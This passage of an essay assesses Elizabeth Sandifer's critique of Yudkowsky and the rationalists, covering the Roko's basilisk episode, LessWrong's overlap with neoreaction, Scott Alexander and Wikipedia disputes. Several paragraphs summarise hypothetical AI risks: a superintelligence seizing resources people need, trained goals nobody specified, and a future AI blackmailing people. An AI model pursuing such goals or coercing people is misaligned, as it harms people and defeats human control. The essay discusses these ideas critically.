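The word "cult" is less fair. It suggests that members cannot contradict the leader, but the most damaging criticism of Yudkowsky's institute, by Holden Karnofsky, appeared on the forum Yudkowsky had founded. A follow-up post there, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, called the essay "excellent" and proposed a separate discussion for each of its objections. Karnofsky did notice that some fans credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality just because his essays seemed clever, but many popular writers attract such uncritical admiration.

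Rationalists were already touchy about this kind of language. In his Slate Star Codex post *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), Scott Alexander answered an earlier critic and named "crackpot" as one of the accusations that stuck to rationalists especially well. He complained that critics picked a holy book and a prophet, showed that both were fallible, and expected the movement to collapse. Sandifer is open to the same complaint. Her post half-jokingly defines rationalists as people who have written about Yudkowsky, so any flaw in him seems to count against them all.

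### How readers received the book

According to Sandifer's roundup of reactions, from about 11 May 2016, Yudkowsky told everyone to stop talking about the book and referred to it only as "[CENSORED]". She joked that he was at least consistent in his reaction to basilisks. But many people avoid publicizing a hostile book without thinking it dangerous to read.

Other rationalists did read the book. Sandifer had offered free review copies to any of them who wanted to "trash it", and several wrote about it at length on Tumblr. The user nostalgebraist wrote a long series of posts with a mixed verdict. Sandifer thought the series a "thoroughly good read" and strengthened a few passages of the manuscript in response.

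Another user, psybersecurity, wrote a three-part review that Sandifer called a "good bad review", because he had tried to understand the book and had sensible reasons for not enjoying it. One part, "Pwning Sandifer", applied her method of deconstruction to her own text. Its strongest objection was to Thomas Ligotti, whom psybersecurity called "pure unadulterated evil". A third user, socialjusticemunchkin, parodied the book's style in roughly ten parts and deliberately left out Part 9, because Moldbug had never finished the ninth part of one of his series.

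Sandifer describes these three reviewers generously, but she writes more about their effort and style than about what they thought of her portrait of Yudkowsky. Still, people in a cult would probably not have written this much about a book their leader had asked them to ignore.

The praise came mostly from outside the rationalist community. Tom Ewing, who writes the music blog Popular, gave the book a review that Sandifer called insightful, funny and complimentary. In July 2016 owlectomy found it "thoughtful, accessible, and well-written", and a relief after the many books that pair philosophy with a popular film or television series. On Goodreads, about 70% of its roughly 460 ratings are four or five stars. Many of these readers probably already liked Sandifer's other work, and a star rating doesn't distinguish the chapters on Moldbug from those on Yudkowsky.

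A later reader, mesh_cos, wrote on The StoryGraph that the book was serviceable on Land and Moldbug but rather pointless as a critique of Yudkowsky. Mesh_cos shares Sandifer's interest in Doctor Who, mysticism and continental philosophy, but had avoided the book as a student after hearing that it deliberately misread rationalist culture. To mesh_cos, that culture had stood for scientific literacy, openness to changing one's mind and "a rejection of messianic authority", which is almost the opposite of a cult.

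### What the basilisk episode shows

Nobody disputes that Roko's post upset Yudkowsky. People disagree about how many others it upset, and about what his ban says about his beliefs.

A LessWrong post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, gives the rationalists' side. Anyone with a few points from other users could post on the forum, so Roko's post didn't show that anybody else agreed with his argument. Other users promptly rejected it, but the ban then gave them little chance to say so, and outsiders pieced the story together from rumours and fragments of the discussion. In 2014 David Auerbach wrote in Slate that LessWrong's users were "freaked out" by the basilisk, but he didn't establish how many of them believed in it.

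The post also complains that RationalWiki mistook Roko's purpose and gave no example of anyone who had used the basilisk to win support or money for AI projects. In the original discussion, a commenter told Roko that threats of torture were more likely to bring an angry mob to the institute's gates than to raise donations. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

A 2021 copy of RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* says that people often posted silly extrapolations of LessWrong's jargon, and that other users voted down and ignored almost all of them. When Roko posted his, however, Yudkowsky "reacted to it hugely". The contrast is good evidence that Yudkowsky took the post seriously, but it is no evidence that other users did. If anything, it suggests that they would normally have ignored the post.

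Yudkowsky explained that he feared some variant of the idea, not Roko's own version. His explanation depends on the concept of an information hazard, an idea that might harm the people who learn it. He saw no reason to leave the post up, since nobody would gain anything by reading it. His angry comment from 2010 largely supports this explanation. In it, he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking the idea through knew enough to be in danger, and he wasn't sure that he did himself.

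But the comment also shows that he meant the danger literally. He thought that people who imagined a distant superintelligence in enough detail might give it a real motive to blackmail them. Most people would find that belief very odd, even in someone who rejects Roko's argument, and Sandifer was entitled to be interested in it.

Yudkowsky's handling of Roko's basilisk made little sense on his own terms. As *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out, if he thought someone might repair the argument, he should not have drawn attention to it by shouting at Roko in public. If he didn't think so, a ban lasting years was a poor way to teach people about information hazards. He later said he had acted "very foolishly".

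The evidence suggests that the basilisk frightened a few other people. Auerbach wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, several users had suffered nightmares and come close to breakdown, but in his comment Yudkowsky only quotes Roko on one person's nightmares and says he wants to prevent more. Gwern, a prominent LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. Even Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), which recommends RationalWiki as the definitive source, says it isn't clear how seriously LessWrong took the idea.

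In 2016 Sandifer agreed with this, writing that the basilisk "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people". In 2022 she told Current Affairs that the "AI cultists" had suffered "an epic meltdown-panic attack" and that everyone was "having a complete emotional meltdown". She mentioned no new evidence for the change. She also said Yudkowsky had warned that talking about the evil AI "brings it into existence". He had actually warned that thinking about it in detail could give it a reason to carry out a threat.

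Sandifer was telling a comic story aloud, which deserves some allowance for exaggeration, but she was telling it to people who had never heard of the episode. Her interviewer, Nathan J. Robinson, came away with the idea that "all these people think the Basilisk from the future is coming". She added that she wasn't suggesting Elon Musk literally believed in it, but she did not tell Robinson that most rationalists didn't believe in it either.

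Her opinion of Yudkowsky also seems to have hardened. In 2016 she included him in the book because he wasn't evil. In 2022, after discussing him along with Yarvin and others, she called "all of the people I've been describing" very stupid and then "very, very evil", without making an exception for him.

### Whether his fears were science fiction

In the same interview Sandifer said that Yudkowsky's warnings had nothing to do with what was happening in AI research and were "purely science fiction". This could mean that he wasn't arguing from real AI systems, or that the danger he describes is imaginary.

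The first claim is a fair description of his early work. He was writing about machines that nobody knew how to build, which was the point of Karnofsky's comparison with Facebook. But Sandifer gets Yudkowsky's argument wrong. She says he fears that an AI will "wake up, achieve sentience" and destroy humans because it sees no point in them. She then quotes his best-known line on the subject, in which the AI neither loves nor hates people, but they are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Such a machine takes what it needs for some other goal, and it could do so without being conscious or having any opinion of humanity.

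Her earlier evidence doesn't support the second claim. In the GiveWell essay she had used against Yudkowsky's institute, Karnofsky took the danger of a superintelligent agent very seriously. He objected that the institute's plan for avoiding it would probably fail, and he considered preventing global catastrophes a promising cause for donors.

Developments in AI have also favoured Yudkowsky over Karnofsky on one point. Developers went beyond tools and now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks without asking a person to approve each step. Yudkowsky was wrong about other things, or at least did not foresee them. He had hoped to specify an AI's goals precisely, but companies train their models on enormous amounts of data, and the models end up with goals that nobody wrote down.

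In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that companies cannot reliably choose the goals of AI systems because they grow the systems through training rather than designing them. They argue that a superintelligence with even slightly different goals would use up what people need to live, and nobody would get a second try. This argument starts from how companies build AI, so "purely science fiction" does not fit it, though Sandifer was speaking three years before the book came out.

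An argument that starts from real technology can still reach a wrong conclusion. In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier found the book more accessible and up to date than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with puzzling examples and premises they never fully explain. These gaps matter because an argument for near-certain extinction needs every step to be very likely. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five hold is about 33%.

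Transformer's *Book Review* was more sympathetic, though it says the book should be a wake-up call but is a chore to read. It portrays Yudkowsky as a tragic figure whose warnings about the power of AI excited some of the people they should have frightened, and it cites the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI. If that is right, the charge that Yudkowsky's work harmed its own aim has some merit, though not for the reasons Karnofsky gave, and Yudkowsky had a good deal to do with AI research.

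## Whether LessWrong helped neoreaction grow

People who argue about LessWrong's part in neoreaction often make different claims. Some say only that the two groups shared members and websites. Others say that LessWrong's users gave neoreactionaries a hearing they could get in few other places, which would have helped a tiny movement find readers. The most serious accusation is that rationalist ideas and habits of thought themselves lead people towards neoreaction.

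In her May 2016 post on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer wrote that rationalists "intersect with neoreaction somewhat heavily", that neoreactionaries had found a willing audience, and that LessWrong's interest in the movement was "at the very least disproportionate compared to the rest of the world". She did not say there that Yudkowsky's ideas turn people into neoreactionaries. A reader could easily get that impression from the book, though, because its method is to look for the monster that a system of thought produces by accident.

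### The links Sandifer listed

Neoreaction cannot have begun on LessWrong, because Moldbug started his blog in 2007, two years before Yudkowsky founded the site. The right-wing site Breitbart claimed in 2016 that it did. Sandifer was more careful, and said only that Moldbug had commented on Overcoming Bias, LessWrong's parent blog. He did so occasionally, so he presumably thought its readers worth talking to, but anyone could comment and he may have persuaded nobody. In a later post, he called LessWrong "Less Wrongthink" and described rationalists as humourless servants of power. Sandifer thought he rejected Yudkowsky "with the ardor only an ex-believer can muster", but gave no evidence that he had ever been a believer.

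Sandifer added that Peter Thiel had funded both Yudkowsky and Moldbug, but she gave no amounts or dates. Even if he supported both generously, the funding is better evidence of his interests than of any influence between the two men.

Michael Anissimov is a stronger example. He worked for Yudkowsky's institute, wrote *A Critique of Democracy: A Guide for Neoreactionaries*, and called his blog More Right, an obvious reference to LessWrong. By his own account, he began reading Moldbug around 2008 and hid his politics from his colleagues because he feared losing his friends. He spoke openly only after his job at the institute ended in 2012. Rationalists linked to More Right at first, then distanced themselves as they found his ideas too extreme. Anissimov came from the centre of Yudkowsky's circle, but he got his politics from Moldbug's blog and did not expect his colleagues to share them.

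Sandifer also pointed to nydwracu, the blogger who had accused her of slander, as someone active in both groups. He replied under her post that people on the alt-right kept getting angry with him for associating with "maybe 1/3 of the rationalists", the ones who hadn't blocked him. This shows some overlap between the groups, though about two-thirds of the rationalists he knew had apparently blocked him.

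Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex, is the hardest case. He wrote a sympathetic summary of neoreaction and then a long rebuttal, the Anti-Reactionary FAQ. Sandifer thought the summary was one of the better ones but complained that the rebuttal got lost in tiny details. If she is right, he may have explained neoreaction more persuasively than he refuted it.

Alexander told the story differently ten years later, in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*. He wrote that he had looked into the movement, decided it was bad and written 30,000 words against it. He said both supporters and enemies then assumed he must like neoreaction just because he had engaged with it. He did not mention his sympathetic summary, which was a slightly better reason to think so than his engagement alone. He also said that neoreactionaries commented on his blog for years afterwards. He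 had no motive to exaggerate this, so it is good evidence that they found an audience among rationalists, though on his blog rather than on LessWrong.

Sandifer also draws a link in the opposite direction. Nick Land's novella *Phyl-Undhu* has a character named Alex Scott, who voices one of Alexander's theories about the Great Filter. Land had evidently read Alexander, but the Great Filter has little to do with democracy or monarchy.

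Sandifer half-jokingly defines rationalists as people who have written about Yudkowsky, which makes the overlap between rationalists and neoreactionaries look larger than it was. The definition includes Moldbug because he wrote a post attacking Yudkowsky, and it also includes Sandifer because her book discusses Yudkowsky.

### The audience on LessWrong

Sandifer's most relevant evidence is testimony. She wrote that many people who had been active on LessWrong remembered a significant group of vocal neoreactionaries and a larger group who were happy to listen to them. She did not name her sources, but LessWrong users were saying similar things at the time.

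In 2014 a user who had discovered neoreaction through LessWrong asked the site's neoreactionaries to explain their views. The thread, *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?*, drew 621 comments. A user called Toggle noticed that posts starting with "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." seemed to outnumber posts by actual neoreactionaries. Toggle called the demand for a racially stratified monarchy "catnip around here", partly because most communities would never debate it, and debating it reminded LessWrong's users how unusual they were. Another commenter had heard of neoreaction only on LessWrong and in one article that a friend had shared as a joke. Gerard wrote that for a long time LessWrong was "the only place you would read this stuff" outside the neoreactionaries' own small group of blogs.

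This is close to what Sandifer described two years later, and much of it comes from people who disliked neoreaction. It doesn't show that the audience agreed with neoreaction. One commenter wanted LessWrong to treat neoreaction like creationism and dismiss it without discussion. Another had upvoted a neoreactionary's answer because it was clear, and warned that such votes might give outsiders the wrong impression. Toggle was worried enough to promise to post about the subject no more than once a month. Yudkowsky wanted people to block neoreactionaries and delete their comments instead of arguing with them, but Anissimov was still posting on LessWrong in 2014.

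Alexander, who used the name Yvain on LessWrong, blamed the forum's association with neoreaction on people discussing it. In his account, somebody associates the forum with neoreactionaries, "even though there are like ten of them here total", and people come to ask about them. The discussion strengthens the association and brings more people with questions, until everyone is sure that LessWrong is full of neoreactionaries. This probably happened to some extent, but his count was too low.

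In January 2015, LessWrong published the results of a user survey with 1,503 respondents. One question offered a long list of political labels, and 29 people (1.9%) chose "Neoreactionary". On a shorter list without that option, 39% called themselves social democrats, 28% liberals, 25% libertarians and 4.5% conservatives. Alexander had reported that about 3% of respondents to the previous survey were neoreactionaries and 1% were ordinary conservatives.

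These numbers show that LessWrong was not mainly a neoreactionary site, but they also support Sandifer's word "disproportionate". In his retrospective, Alexander described the whole movement as "a few hundred very online people". If it had 300 members, the 29 in the survey would be almost a tenth of them. The fraction is rough, because his figure was partly a jibe and some respondents may have picked the label for fun, but probably few other general discussion forums had such a large share of the movement.

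The survey cannot measure the larger group Sandifer had in mind, people who called themselves liberals or libertarians but still took neoreaction seriously, because they had to choose a single label and would probably have chosen one of those. The *SSC Survey*, which Alexander ran for his blog's readers, was better for this purpose. Its question "Do you identify as a neoreactionary?" was separate from political affiliation, so a libertarian could also say yes. Someone who merely enjoyed the arguments would still have answered no.

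### Whether rationalist ideas lead to neoreaction

In the 2014 thread, one commenter argued that LessWrong's ideas prepare people for neoreaction. By this account, readers learned on LessWrong that the universe does not care about fairness or equality. They also learned to think about systems that optimize for a goal, which made the leap to seeing democracy as a massive failure of control "almost trivial". Game theory helped them analyse the incentives of voters and officials, and an interest in taboos made them suspicious when respectable people refused to discuss something.

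The argument has a large gap at each step. An indifferent universe gives nobody a reason to prefer kings. Anyone who uses game theory to ask why elected officials govern badly should ask the same about a dictator whom nobody can remove. Neoreactionaries did get some of their vocabulary from LessWrong, as another commenter noticed, and this must have made it easier to get people there to listen to them.

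The survey is also evidence against the claim that LessWrong helped neoreaction grow. Nearly all respondents had encountered the same ideas, yet two-thirds called themselves liberals or social democrats. But the survey did not record what people had believed before they found LessWrong, and it missed anyone who had become a neoreactionary and left. Some sympathizers said that neoreactionaries had left because the forum was a poor place for politically incorrect discussion.

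LessWrong plays little part in the personal stories in the thread. One commenter had grown up in Massachusetts and become conservative out of disgust with the Democrats. Another had already been interested for years in how ideas of the sacred shape supposedly secular groups when he or she read Moldbug, and found neoreactionaries friendly to the subject. Two stories prove very little, but they suggest that people brought existing concerns to neoreaction.

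### "The Beigeness" and Scott Alexander

In February 2021 the New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", an article about Slate Star Codex and its readers. *The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the controversy that followed, lists Sandifer among the writers who took the newspaper's side. The essay argues that the Times misrepresented the blog and greatly exaggerated the rationalists' influence in Silicon Valley. It rejects the popular theory that the article was a deliberate "hit job" and instead blames the way reporters choose a frame before they know their subject, for example by expecting every internet subculture to be another Gamergate and then interpreting it that way.

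Sandifer's own essay on Alexander, "The Beigeness, or How to Kill People with Bad Writing", was out by 14 March. That day I Don't Speak German (2021), a podcast featuring her colleague Jack Graham, had her and Gerard on to discuss Alexander. The essay attacks a way of writing, and its central passage appears in *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a blog post very hostile to Alexander.

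Sandifer thinks Alexander relies on length and mildness to persuade readers when he should rely on arguments. Readers feel intelligent, she argues, because they are spending a long time on a serious subject. Each paragraph says very little, and what it does say often rests on what she calls "small bullshits", arguments too minor to stop for. These add up, sometimes to a platitude and sometimes to "something deeply destructive", and the reader arrives at a conclusion that Alexander has never directly defended. She also thinks he implies things through metaphor and leaves out context that would complicate them.

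The blog post quotes a passage that fits this description well, from a newsletter Alexander wrote in February 2025. He criticized DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, predicting that it would save about 1% of the budget while driving the best employees out of government. Then he wrote, "I freely admit that DEI also did this", meaning that diversity programmes had done the same. This is a large and disputed claim, but he phrases it as a fair-minded concession and gives no evidence for it in the passage. A reader who has just agreed with him about Trump could easily fail to question it.

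Other examples in the same post fit less well. The journalist Kevin Drum pointed out that Alexander had said the US Food and Drug Administration usually does its job well, after writing in an earlier post that it did stupid and destructive things "every single hour of every single day". The contradiction is real, but the earlier remark is not beige.

Sandifer's theory is also hard to disprove. She says that Alexander's posts are deliberately long so that "smoking guns" are hard to find, which means that failing to find one is no defence. In 2016 she had complained that his rebuttal of neoreaction was too detailed, so he would have had trouble satisfying her by writing more carefully. A critic could also say that her own title essay, which she called oblique, implies its conclusions at great length, as she says his posts do.

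She goes further in a three-point summary that the blog post reproduces. She says that Alexander belongs to a part of the rationalist community "seduced by pseudoscientific ideas about the genetics of race", that white supremacists routinely exploit that community's tolerance, and that his blog is "extremely fertile grounds for white nationalist recruitment". She allows that he may be as innocent as he seems, but says he can't claim ignorance of what his blog does.

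Alexander describes his position differently. He calls neoreaction "a few interesting ideas and many terrible ideas", and says engaging with it brought him years of harassment. In an older comment, which the same blog post quotes against him, he said that reactionaries "have some good ideas" but that he disliked the story they told about them, and that he felt the same about communists, feminists and libertarians. He also said he liked eugenics, but objected that a plan to make a basic income conditional on sterilization came too close to coercion.

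That last remark makes it harder to see him as a neutral observer who merely let neoreactionaries talk, but it does not establish that his blog recruited anyone. His own account confirms that neoreactionaries commented on his blog. To show recruitment, Sandifer would need to identify readers who arrived with other views and became neoreactionaries there.

### Gerard and Wikipedia

Gerard's critics think he did more than anyone to connect LessWrong with neoreaction in the public mind. They base this mainly on his Wikipedia edits. The technology site TechCrunch had said in one sentence that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on forums such as Hacker News and LessWrong. In 2016, soon after advertising Sandifer's Kickstarter, Gerard began defending a mention of neoreaction in Wikipedia's article on LessWrong.

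When another editor objected that neoreactionaries were rare on LessWrong, Gerard added the survey figure of under 2%. He later questioned its reliability, and removed it when he gave neoreaction its own section. He also cited an essay by Adam Riggio about *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book Gerard had helped research and edit. In 2019 an editor called PDVk complained that all the section's sources had taken the claim from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article or from RationalWiki, where Gerard was also a prolific editor. Gerard called this a conspiracy theory and asked for proof. He answered such objections by saying that Wikipedia follows published sources and that he had cited some.

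The critics are right that these sources are less independent than they look. Sandifer, Riggio and Wikipedia all make the same claim, and Gerard contributed to two of the three. He also said he had sent the Times's reporter so much material that he could "see the ghosts" of it in the 2021 article.

But Gerard cannot have invented the association in 2016, because Alexander was already complaining about it in the 2014 thread, where people also discussed the TechCrunch article. Gerard may have contributed even then, since he had begun adding LessWrong to RationalWiki's page on neoreaction earlier that year. But the users who called neoreaction "catnip" were describing what they saw on their own forum.

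One reader who admired the case against Gerard still thought it understated the link between LessWrong and neoreaction. The reader cited the party Yarvin held in 2024 after Manifest, a forecasting conference popular with rationalists. The party suggests that some social contact lasted well beyond LessWrong's 2014 arguments, though the guests did not necessarily share Yarvin's wish to abolish elections.

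### What became of neoreaction

Alexander concludes in his retrospective that neoreaction was "stillborn". Its supporters had wanted competent elites to rule ordinary people, but in 2016 the American right chose a populist who attacked elites. The alt-right won over the young conservatives who wanted something more shocking than the Republican Party. Alexander thinks Yarvin then adapted his ideas to the Trump era, and now praises democracy because voters can use it to install a strong leader.

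He also suggests that neoreaction attracted some decent people because they first met certain interesting ideas there, such as the complaint that rich democracies could no longer build houses and railways, and thought they had to accept monarchy as well. Later movements offered the same ideas without monarchy. Campaigners for more housing took up the complaint about building, and supporters of charter cities proposed letting companies develop small areas under a country's general oversight. If Alexander is right, a forum that discussed neoreaction at length could have helped it by being where curious people first heard these ideas.

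Calling neoreaction "stillborn" now looks hasty. Yuk Hui argued in 2025 that neoreactionaries had reached the White House through J. D. Vance. If so, the movement gained more influence than one would expect from its few hundred bloggers, but that would be little evidence that LessWrong helped it grow. Yarvin had a blog and readers before the forum existed, and Peter Thiel's money had the most obvious political use of the shared links Sandifer listed in 2016.
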